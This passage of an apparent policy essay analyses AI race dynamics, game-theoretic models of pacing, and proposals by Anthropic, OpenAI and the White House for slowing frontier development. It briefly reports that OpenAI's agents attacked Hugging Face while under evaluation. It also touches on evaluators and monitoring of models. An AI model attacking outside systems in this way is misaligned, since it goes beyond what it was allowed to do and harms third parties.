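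A release delay reduces the danger from misaligned AI much less than a limit on development does. It gives companies time to test a model before the public uses it, but they can keep training more powerful ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability, which a release delay doesn't do. A delay may also hide little if the company announces what its model can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

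### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Some researchers think distillation matters less than these figures imply. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher who also uses the technique, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large gains come from later reinforcement learning. Chinese experts could also write the data themselves, although this would be slower and more expensive. Chan told a US House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese companies have made genuine innovations of their own.

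The number of messages that Chinese companies collected doesn't show how much distillation helped them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the campaigns Anthropic reported probably had very mixed effects, and nobody knows how much copying went undetected. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry. Much of that work produces small, cheap models for particular jobs, so the popularity of distillation doesn't show that China's best models depend on it.

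A more serious problem for the estimate is that followers may stop depending on the leader. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly did so partly because he feared the White House's reaction and partly because he thought copying Claude could help ByteDance close the gap but would make it difficult to go further. Large companies like ByteDance can also use data from their other businesses, so Interconnected expects a crackdown on distillation to affect them less than it affects independent start-ups.

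American companies are also pushing followers towards independence. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99% and may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. If the safeguards last, the American lead could grow towards 13 months. But Chinese companies would then lose little from a later American slowdown, so a complete six-month stop would shorten the lead by almost six months. An official who wants to use the safeguards to make room for a slowdown therefore shouldn't also count on the slowdown to hold Chinese companies back much.

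Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk explains that companies can hide a model's reasoning more easily than its actions, such as editing files and running tests, which often take place on the customer's computer. Chinese companies can train on those actions and check the resulting code themselves. They also seem to have copied the most in coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. So copying may continue longest in the area where losing the lead would be most dangerous.

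After catching up, an independent follower would still have to advance the frontier itself. TheZvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially in the ability to do this. China might slow down once it has nobody left to learn from, though it would also have strong researchers and a proven method. No one has yet seen a Chinese company work at the frontier without an American one ahead of it, so it is unclear how well China would do.

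Even an accurate estimate won't settle how much of the lead is worth giving up. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down. None had a clear answer, Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Officials who never name a minimum can reject every slowdown, however large the lead becomes. If drafting recovers half of the lead, an official who would accept a lead of four months could approve halving the computing power for AI development, but not cutting it by three quarters.

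## Judging whether an agreement to slow down will hold

In the earlier example, a joint slowdown was worth about twice as much as a slowdown by C alone, if R kept its word. How far C has to trust R depends on how much C would lose if R cheated. Suppose C's chance of being first falls from 40% to 38% if both slow down, but to 30% if R secretly carries on at full speed. Agreeing then raises the expected value by 0.033 if R is honest and lowers it by 0.023 if R cheats. C should agree if it thinks R is more than 41% likely to keep its word.

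Now suppose inspectors would catch R cheating halfway through, and C would then return to full speed. C would gain only half the extra safety, but its chance of being first would fall only to 35%. R's cheating would lower the expected value by just 0.010, so C would need to think R only 24% likely to be honest for the agreement to be worthwhile. Developers who distrust each other can therefore gain from an agreement if they would discover cheating quickly. But this calculation takes R's honesty as given and doesn't show when R would have a reason to be honest.

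### A game in which firms can change speed

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, examine those reasons in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They wanted to know when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Their game works as follows:

1. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Speed adds to capability, so a firm that races for a year gains one unit.
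2. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is between 0 and 1. The firms can't change it.
3. There is no danger until the more capable firm passes the level that safety knowledge has reached. Beyond that level, a disaster can happen at any time. Its probability per unit of time, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety.
4. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
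5. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Firms that keep exactly level with safety, at speed g, are pacing. To compare this with racing, suppose that the hazard is constant above the safety level, that firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 a year, that α − β is 0.2 and that g is 0.5:

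- If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year and there is no risk. Each firm's future profits are worth 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times its current annual profit.
- If both race, their profits grow at 0.2 a year, and the hazard acts as an extra discount. With a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.2 + 0.05) = 6.7.
- With a hazard of 0.15, racing is worth 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.2 + 0.15) = 4.

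Pacing and racing are worth the same when the hazard is 0.10. But this only compares what the firms get when both do the same thing, and a firm might still gain by racing while its rival paces. Fudenberg and Koh therefore looked for equilibria, where neither firm would gain by switching alone. With a constant hazard, their theorem gives three regions:

- **Only racing.** If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.10 here, permanent pacing can't last. When the hazard is 0.05, a firm that races gets at least 6.7 whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to settle for 5.
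- **Both.** If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria.
- **Only pacing.** If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing isn't. A firm that is ahead would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

The upper boundary depends on α itself. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, it is 0.20, so a hazard of 0.15 falls in the region where both outcomes are possible. Two years of development show why:

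- If both firms race, there is a 26% chance of disaster, so each firm's expected profit at the end is 74% of what a race without a disaster would bring.
- If both pace, there is no disaster, and each firm's profit is 82% of that amount.
- If a firm that is one unit ahead paces while its rival races to catch up, there is no disaster during the two years. But the leader's profit is only 67% of what it would have been.

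Each firm would rather pace with its rival than race, but would rather race than pace alone. In this region, a firm can't get both to pace just by slowing down, because the result depends on what the rival does after catching up.

The firms can keep each other pacing if both threaten to race forever once either cheats. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this region the threat works whenever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. But one false alarm would end the agreement permanently, so real companies would probably want a milder first response, such as an inspection.

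In the pacing equilibrium, when one firm starts ahead, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader slows down or pauses, sometimes after racing a little longer. The firms then continue as equals, so under the agreement the leader gives up its lead. That may suit a company that cares only about profit, but someone who thinks R's future would be much worse than C's would value the lead for a reason the game leaves out.

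The firms also have to agree early enough. With a hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two tied firms would pause if safety could catch up with them within about a year. If catching up took longer, they would race, because they would lose too much growth by pausing and the systems they had already built would stay dangerous in the meantime.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two boundaries fall to 0.05 and 0.10, and racing is no longer stable for firms facing a hazard of 0.15. But research that lowers the hazard without speeding up later safety work can have the opposite effect. With g still at 0.5, reducing the hazard from 0.15 to 0.05 would move the firms into the region where they only race. This resembles the danger in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, where a modest safety discovery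 leads both sides to stop waiting.

The game has only two firms, which agree about the size of the risk and ignore any harm to outsiders. Executives who cared about that harm would find pacing more attractive than the formulas imply.

### Why information helps in one model and hurts in another

In another version of the game, a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model. A firm that cheats builds up a lead before its rival notices, and the rival can't recover that lead by racing at the same top speed. Fudenberg and Koh show that between the two boundaries, pacing lasts only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough.

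With the numbers above, pacing can survive a delay in noticing cheating of up to about three years if the hazard is 0.15, but only about six months if it is 0.11. At 0.10, the firms have to notice cheating immediately. These figures are original calculations from the published formula, and nobody knows the real hazard. They show that when racing and pacing are almost equally attractive, even a short period of secrecy can ruin an agreement. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, so delays of this length are realistic.

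In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, public information could make the race more dangerous than private information. The teams in that model choose their precautions only once, so none can later reward another for restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, by contrast, the firms keep choosing, so a firm that expects its rival to notice cheating and respond has less reason to cheat.

The firms also use the information for different purposes. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is, which can frighten them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has broken its promise. An official designing an agreement might be able to provide the second kind of information without the first. For example, inspectors could report whether a company had started a forbidden training run without revealing how well its unreleased models perform. The other companies would then have to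 trust the inspectors.

The version of the game with hidden progress assumes that a model poses no danger until it is released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them, so secrecy can be more dangerous than the game implies.

### Four conditions for an agreement

These results suggest checking four things before relying on an agreement:

- Do all the developers that matter fear a disaster enough to prefer a joint slowdown?
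- Can they see whether the others are complying?
- Would they discover cheating while they still had time to respond?
- What would happen to a developer that cheated?

Several proposals made in the autumn of 2026 meet some of these conditions, but none of those already in force meets all four.

#### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

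1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

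Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI promised to do the same within a day, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

Embedded evaluators mainly improve visibility into a company's work. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Embedded evaluators could also help rivals discover cheating sooner, because they can see a training run before the company announces a product. Fudenberg and Koh mention such evaluators as a way to make pacing possible under more conditions.

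In practice, evaluators seem to get less access than promised. TheZvi reports that companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them all the access an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual property. If evaluators can't see the newest training runs, they may learn about a violation only after it has given the company a lead.

The other two steps are much less developed. According to the Indian Express, Amodei suggests starting with narrow agreements between the United States and China, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons. A shared limit on the pace of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, could come later. He hopes a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate.

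In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader lets the follower catch up, whereas Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead. China would have less reason to accept limits that kept it behind, though it might still accept them if it feared losing control of AI. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries, but they wrote the game for companies.

#### The five principles of 30 November

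Amodei's September plan relied heavily on voluntary action, although he had already called in June for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. In his second essay, he set out what a law should contain. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
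2. Government agencies, or testers they have approved, test and audit the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
4. After training a much more capable model, a developer waits about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
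5. If a model reaches a certain level of capability without meeting the matching safety and security standards, the authorities can stop its training or use.

A law like this would do more about enforcement than the September plan. A company couldn't leave whenever it liked, and an authority could stop a dangerous project before the other developers had to respond by racing.

The waiting period is the most direct limit on speed. If a company finished a new frontier model every six months, it would have to keep each one out of capability research for a third to a half of that time. The company could still use its previous model, so its progress would slow by less than that fraction. The wait would also give evaluators time to study the new model before it helped build a successor.

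Anthropic's 14-day rule is a trial of the same idea, but it is less than a quarter as long as the shorter legal wait. No agency can extend it, and Anthropic can end the trial. The rule shows that a company can try such a limit without waiting for Congress, but two weeks may be too short for outsiders to find a problem, let alone for rivals to agree on a response.

The power to block a model matters only if authorities can use it in time. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of an earlier Anthropic proposal. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would allow a block only if a model threatened more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Officials would have to predict such harm. The attack on Hugging Face did almost no economic damage, so it could justify a block only if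 officials expected a later system to do something much worse.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. The five November principles don't settle where the bar should be, so Congress could pass a law that follows all of them but rarely stops anything. TheZvi similarly worries that if nobody has the power to reject risk reports and audits, a company could meet those requirements only on paper.

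#### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

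OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit. It would base the rules for passing the first limit mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. The company complained that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it lacks visibility. To help, OpenAI has promised to publish its own perplexity results.

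Publishing those figures is a start, but they may be difficult to use in an agreement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while making its system much more capable in other ways. OpenAI calculates its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

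OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. The proposal relies on an agreement between companies and gives governments no particular role. It could become the basis of a shared standard, and Diario TI notes that Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step toward one. Until the companies fill in the missing parts, the proposal meets at most one of the four conditions, shared fear.

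#### The White House accord and talks with China

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

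The accord includes companies that showed little interest in slowing down, an advantage over a promise by Anthropic and OpenAI alone. But Trump called it only "morally binding", and no court can enforce it. Auditors might find that a company had broken its word but have no power to stop it. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could comply fully and still race its competitors.

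Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The incident channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Regular talks might also reveal whether both governments fear losing control of AI, which they would need to know before negotiating a limit. But neither country has promised to slow down, so inspectors would have nothing to check yet. China's response to the wider pacing proposal is better discussed with the case for backing a country.

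### What is binding

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who would check | Consequence of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary promise | The evaluators | Damage to reputation |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary trial | No outsider has promised to | Damage to reputation |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposal for a law | Agencies, approved testers and embedded evaluators | Authorities could block training, use or release |
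| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposal to other companies | Not specified | Not specified |
| White House accord | Signed, but not legally enforceable | An outside auditor | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and an incident channel | No limits to check | No limits to break |

So none of these measures legally requires any developer to slow down. Some American states, including California, New York and Illinois, have passed binding laws on frontier AI, but Amodei describes these as transparency laws. They can help people see what a company is doing, but they don't limit how fast it develops AI.

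Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a law that goes much further than Amodei's. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that their bill would ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would remove the dispute over how fast is safe, but it would still need a test for which systems are too powerful and inspectors who could find a secret project.

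Amodei opposes a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, his company, Anthropic, had been somewhat more open to one. Fortune reported that it would support a pause if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. This conditional support isn't evidence that Anthropic would stop alone.

### The objection that large companies would control the rules

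David Sacks accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture, or control of the rules meant to restrain them. In a reply to Amodei and Altman, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and can simply slow down if their unreleased models are frightening. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

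Sacks also argued that companies already have a commercial reason to be careful, because their customers dislike unpredictable models and victims of a serious cyberattack could sue. He prefers this kind of liability to an approval process. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that strict European product-liability rules start on 9 December.

Townhall adds that a large company can easily afford audits but a start-up may not be able to. As a warning, it cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former American airline regulator, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years. Amodei's principles cover only developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups wouldn't have to pay for audits. But a company trying to catch up would have to start paying just as it became a serious competitor, which is when the leaders would most like to stop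 it.

The November essay answers part of this criticism. Amodei wants to keep existing liability even for companies that follow the new rules, and he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Both would be costly for Anthropic. He doesn't think liability alone is enough, and TheZvi agrees. A court can make a company pay for a limited accident, but no payment could make up for a disaster that killed everyone or destroyed the company and the court.

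The leaked October draft is better evidence for Sacks's view. Anthropic's private proposal seems to have been weaker than safety advocates wanted in the part that would have limited Anthropic most. That is a good reason for legislators not to let one company write the details, though it doesn't make all regulation a trick.

Sacks also calls METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If rivals believed this, even an honest evaluator would have trouble reassuring them. Congress could reduce the problem by letting a public agency choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on all the leading developers. The agency could also rotate evaluators between companies, as long as it protected trade secrets.

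Fudenberg and Koh's game partly supports Sacks's demand that the companies simply slow down. Two firms can sometimes do so without government involvement if both fear disaster and can watch each other. The argument is much weaker with more than two serious competitors. The Townhall column that quotes Sacks on the duopoly also calls AI one of the most competitive industries in America. If that is right, Anthropic and OpenAI can't control the pace by themselves. Google's stream of new models also suggests that they can't.

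Distrust of Amodei can also lead to the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and argues that regulation shapes which uses of a technology make money. A reader who shares his suspicion should want stronger public rules and less company influence.

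### The objection from competition law

An agreement between rivals to limit their progress could look like a cartel, because customers might have to wait longer for better products and pay more for existing ones. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and good intentions may not protect the companies involved. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Sacks replied that the companies were only pretending to need competition law suspended.

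Without an agreement, each company can still announce its own safety rule and let outsiders check it, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game don't have to talk to each other either, because each responds to what it sees. But when both racing and pacing are possible outcomes, rivals may need to talk to reach the better one, and those conversations carry the greatest legal risk.

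A law avoids most of this problem, because the companies don't have to agree on a waiting period among themselves if Congress sets one. Congress could also allow talks on narrowly defined safety limits while prohibiting discussion of prices or customers. An official from the competition authorities could attend. A funder who wants a voluntary agreement to succeed should probably pay for competition lawyers before funding a campaign to get the chief executives to sign.

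### The objection that somebody will defect

Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who said in June that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never take part. Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, so he was at least willing to support the idea in public. But Giansiracusa was predicting what Musk would do, and supporting an essay did not commit Musk to slowing down.

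InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's view that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If a single defector can cause a disaster, an agreement that restrains most companies leaves part of the danger in place. Such an agreement can still lower the risk, because fewer companies are taking chances and the defector may have less to copy from the others.

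Sacks makes a similar argument about countries. He told CBS News that if America paused all development, China would "race ahead", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. But a slowdown shorter than the time China needs to catch up leaves the United States time to respond if talks fail. Export controls could give it more time, which is why Amodei wants them alongside his domestic rules.

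The right response to a violation depends on how soon the other companies discover it and how advanced the violator is. If a small company trailing the leaders breaks the agreement for six weeks, a warning may be enough. If the violator is close to automating its research, the others might reasonably abandon their own limits at once. An agreement should describe these responses in advance, because a company that doesn't know how its rivals will react may expect them to do nothing.

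### Karnofsky's objection that this is not a coordination failure

Everything so far assumes that developers would prefer a joint slowdown if they could trust each other. Karnofsky disagreed in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, arguing that the race is not a coordination failure, since most developers would race anyway.

His claim fits Fudenberg and Koh's game if the firms disagree about the hazard. Suppose C thinks it is 0.15 and R thinks it is 0.05. Both then value pacing at 5, but C values racing at 4 and R values it at 6.7. R would reject the agreement even if it could watch C perfectly, so inspectors wouldn't help until R changed its mind.

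More industry leaders say they want to slow down now than when Karnofsky spoke. Fudenberg and Koh list Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the supporters of Amodei's September proposal, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter about pacing. OpenAI also made a real sacrifice when it paused. These events count against the strongest version of Karnofsky's claim. But public support requires little sacrifice, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg still doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down.

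If Karnofsky is right about even one leading developer, a law could work where a promise wouldn't, because a law can make racing less valuable even to people who don't fear a disaster. In the example, R would stop preferring to race if it expected penalties to cut the value of racing by at least a quarter, from 6.7 to 5. A fine that R could treat as a normal business expense would be too small. The power to block a training run might be enough, if R believed the authorities would use it.

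Someone deciding whether to work on an agreement can look for evidence of whether the main obstacle is companies' desire to race or their lack of trust in each other. If a company refuses limits even when its rivals accept them and inspectors can verify compliance, it probably wants to race. If it asks for the same limits on everyone and opens its training records to inspection, trust may be the main obstacle. A company that asks for limits on everyone but resists inspection has given little evidence that it would keep its word.

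## Backing a careful company

No agreement yet requires any developer to slow down, so someone who worries about the race may prefer to back a company that seems careful. They could found one, invest in one, work for one or buy its products. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded with this aim, and both have since changed the promises that attracted their early supporters.

### What a careful company could do

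A careful company could help in at least five ways, and they require different positions in the race:

| Way of helping | Position the company needs |
|---|---|
| Building transformative AI first and using it well | First place |
| Using a lead to slow down at the critical time | First place, by a wide enough margin |
| Doing safety research on the strongest models | Close to the frontier |
| Setting practices that rivals copy | Strong enough to compete with them for staff or customers |
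| Informing governments and the public | Close to the frontier |

Researchers can study deception in a model that is a few months behind the best one, and the company can tell a government what they find. So a supporter who mainly wants research, good examples and honest warnings has little reason to fund the company's attempt to take the lead, unless the company would stop being competitive without that attempt.

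Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, bases his case for working there mostly on ways the company can help without being in first place. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a competitive company can make safety measures easy enough for others to adopt, put pressure on rivals by attracting recruits who want to work somewhere responsible, and show the world how its models behave. A few years earlier, he had thought Anthropic might have to choose between becoming irrelevant and acting like everyone else. By 2025 he thought it had avoided both, but he warned that this might not last.

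Karnofsky's model was the campaign for cage-free eggs. Campaigners persuaded many grocers and fast-food companies to promise to buy them, because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. He wants AI companies to adopt similarly cheap measures, and he accepts that these would improve a bad situation without making it good. He doesn't think everyone who works on AI safety should join Anthropic. A non-profit can offer neutrality, though he couldn't offer it himself because he is married to Anthropic's president.

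### How support could backfire

A new company adds a competitor, which raises the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model. It also needs money and researchers, and if its mission attracts people who would otherwise have stayed out of AI development, the whole field speeds up. Rivals may also hurry, as OpenAI did when it heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

The company may also absorb its critics. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, said a company could hire many worried people with the best intentions, but competition could then force it to spend most of its resources on keeping up. Karnofsky called this a completely legitimate concern and said he still had it.

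Anthropic has promised not to use its contracts to discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Jacob Coxon's accusations after he resigned show that former employees can be very critical. But people with most of their savings in the company's shares are not independent of it, even if their contracts let them raise concerns.

The earlier example shows how much good a company has to do to make up for the hurry it causes. Suppose that C's chance of winning stays at 40%. Its presence makes both developers hurry, but R copies some of its safety practices:

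1. Each point of safety that both developers lose lowers the expected value by 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.0082.
2. Each point that copying adds to R's safety raises it by 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.0042.

R has to gain almost two points from copying C for every point that both lose by hurrying. Someone who supports C for the example it sets should therefore check how much safer that example has made its rivals.

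### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI was the careful alternative before Anthropic existed. In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit that would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and wanted AI to be distributed as widely and evenly as possible. The copy of the announcement in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, has "as is possible safely", while the version on OpenAI's site omits "safely". That one word means little, but OpenAI later made a much more important promise about safety.

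OpenAI's 2018 charter expressed concern that the last stage of development could become a race without time for precautions. OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. Armstrong and colleagues would probably have approved, since they favoured encouraging teams to merge.

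The promise had weaknesses from the start. OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values, whether the rival was careful enough and how close it was to success. OpenAI also left the details to case-by-case agreements. Outsiders would have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken its word, and a company that believed in its own mission could easily conclude that no rival qualified.

The charter also says that OpenAI believed it had to compete at the cutting edge because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. An early supporter who accepted that argument was backing speed as well as the promise to step aside. *OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as evidence that the company's structure encouraged good behaviour.

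OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention of stepping aside in them and concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so. That may go slightly too far, because the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. But nobody should now count on the old promise to step aside, because in a policy agenda published the same month, OpenAI (2026) said that five principles guided its work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

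A change of mind about the main danger might be a better explanation than greed alone for why OpenAI gave up this promise. In April, Altman compared artificial general intelligence to a "ring of power" and wrote that the solution was for no one to have it. Someone who fears concentrated power could see joining the leading project as a mistake. The new principles also mention working with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, which could lead to a joint slowdown. But dropping the promise also suited OpenAI commercially.

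OpenAI's mission statement changed too, losing the word "safely." Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects this with the company's restructuring into a for-profit. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, dates the change to 2024, when OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity.

Early supporters had more influence over OpenAI than most people will have over any AI company. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, and Karnofsky sat on its board for four years. Wiblin, who says he felt somewhat duped, made a rough guess that OpenAI had lived up to about 40% of its early promises. But OpenAI also paused training twice in 2026, after dropping much of its early mission language, so the wording of its mission is a poor guide to whether it will act carefully.

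### Anthropic and the race to the top

Anthropic's founders made much the same case for competing as OpenAI's charter had. In *Core views on AI safety*, the company argued that some safety methods work only on large models and that some dangers may appear only there, so careful researchers need access to systems near the frontier. It acknowledged that such research could also speed up the development of dangerous technology.

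Anthropic's answer to this problem is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". The company tries to show that a responsible practice is feasible, then relies on competition for staff and customers to make rivals adopt it. The best test of this idea is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023. In it, the company promised stricter safeguards if its models reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

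Anthropic (2026) reviewed the results when it rewrote the policy in February. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies had also added filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union had begun requiring developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

Anthropic was judging its own success, and it can't know what would have happened otherwise. Karnofsky had developed the basic idea with METR, which also pitched it to companies, so rivals might have adopted something similar anyway. But Anthropic's example probably helped. Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that policymakers care enormously about whether companies can carry out a safety measure without losing much speed. A company that already carries out the measure can answer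 that question better than a non-profit.

The policy also changed Anthropic itself. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the company's filters largely because the policy put pressure on them to make its models hard to misuse. Dozens of small decisions across the company had to fit together, and a public goal helped. He remains unsure whether this particular goal deserved all the effort.

Rivals mostly copied measures that were fairly cheap. Anthropic says the filters and other protections came at a reasonable cost. Training on human feedback spread even more widely, but it makes products more useful, so people disagree about whether its success shows much about safety. Anthropic concluded that some of the safeguards it planned for later, more dangerous models might be impossible without collective action. A RAND report that Anthropic cites describes security against the most capable state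 hackers as "currently not possible". Competition for staff and customers seems unlikely to make rivals copy anything that expensive.

The policy did less to inform governments. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade others to act, but its tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed one. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the results are in.

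Zvi Mowshowitz's objection that Anthropic makes its rivals hurry applies here too, because the company is in a race to the top and a race to superintelligence at the same time. He notes in TheZvi that a company can race to the top without being first. If so, Anthropic could stay slightly behind its rivals, putting less pressure on them while keeping most of the benefit.

Mowshowitz also has a small doubt about relying on recruits to spread good practices. Some may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

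The best reply to the larger objection is probably that a company that aimed for second place would find it hard to stay there. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic can do its safety work and remain competitive partly because that work attracts talented people, many of whom also want to use the strongest models. A company that aimed for second place might lose them and end up fifth. This argument is plausible, but a company could always use it as an excuse to go faster. Supporters could reasonably ask what Anthropic would do differently if it wanted only to stay close to the frontier.

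### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy contained its most demanding promise. Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund also describe this as a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

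The February 2026 version replaced it with promises that depend on competitors. They appear in this form in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July:

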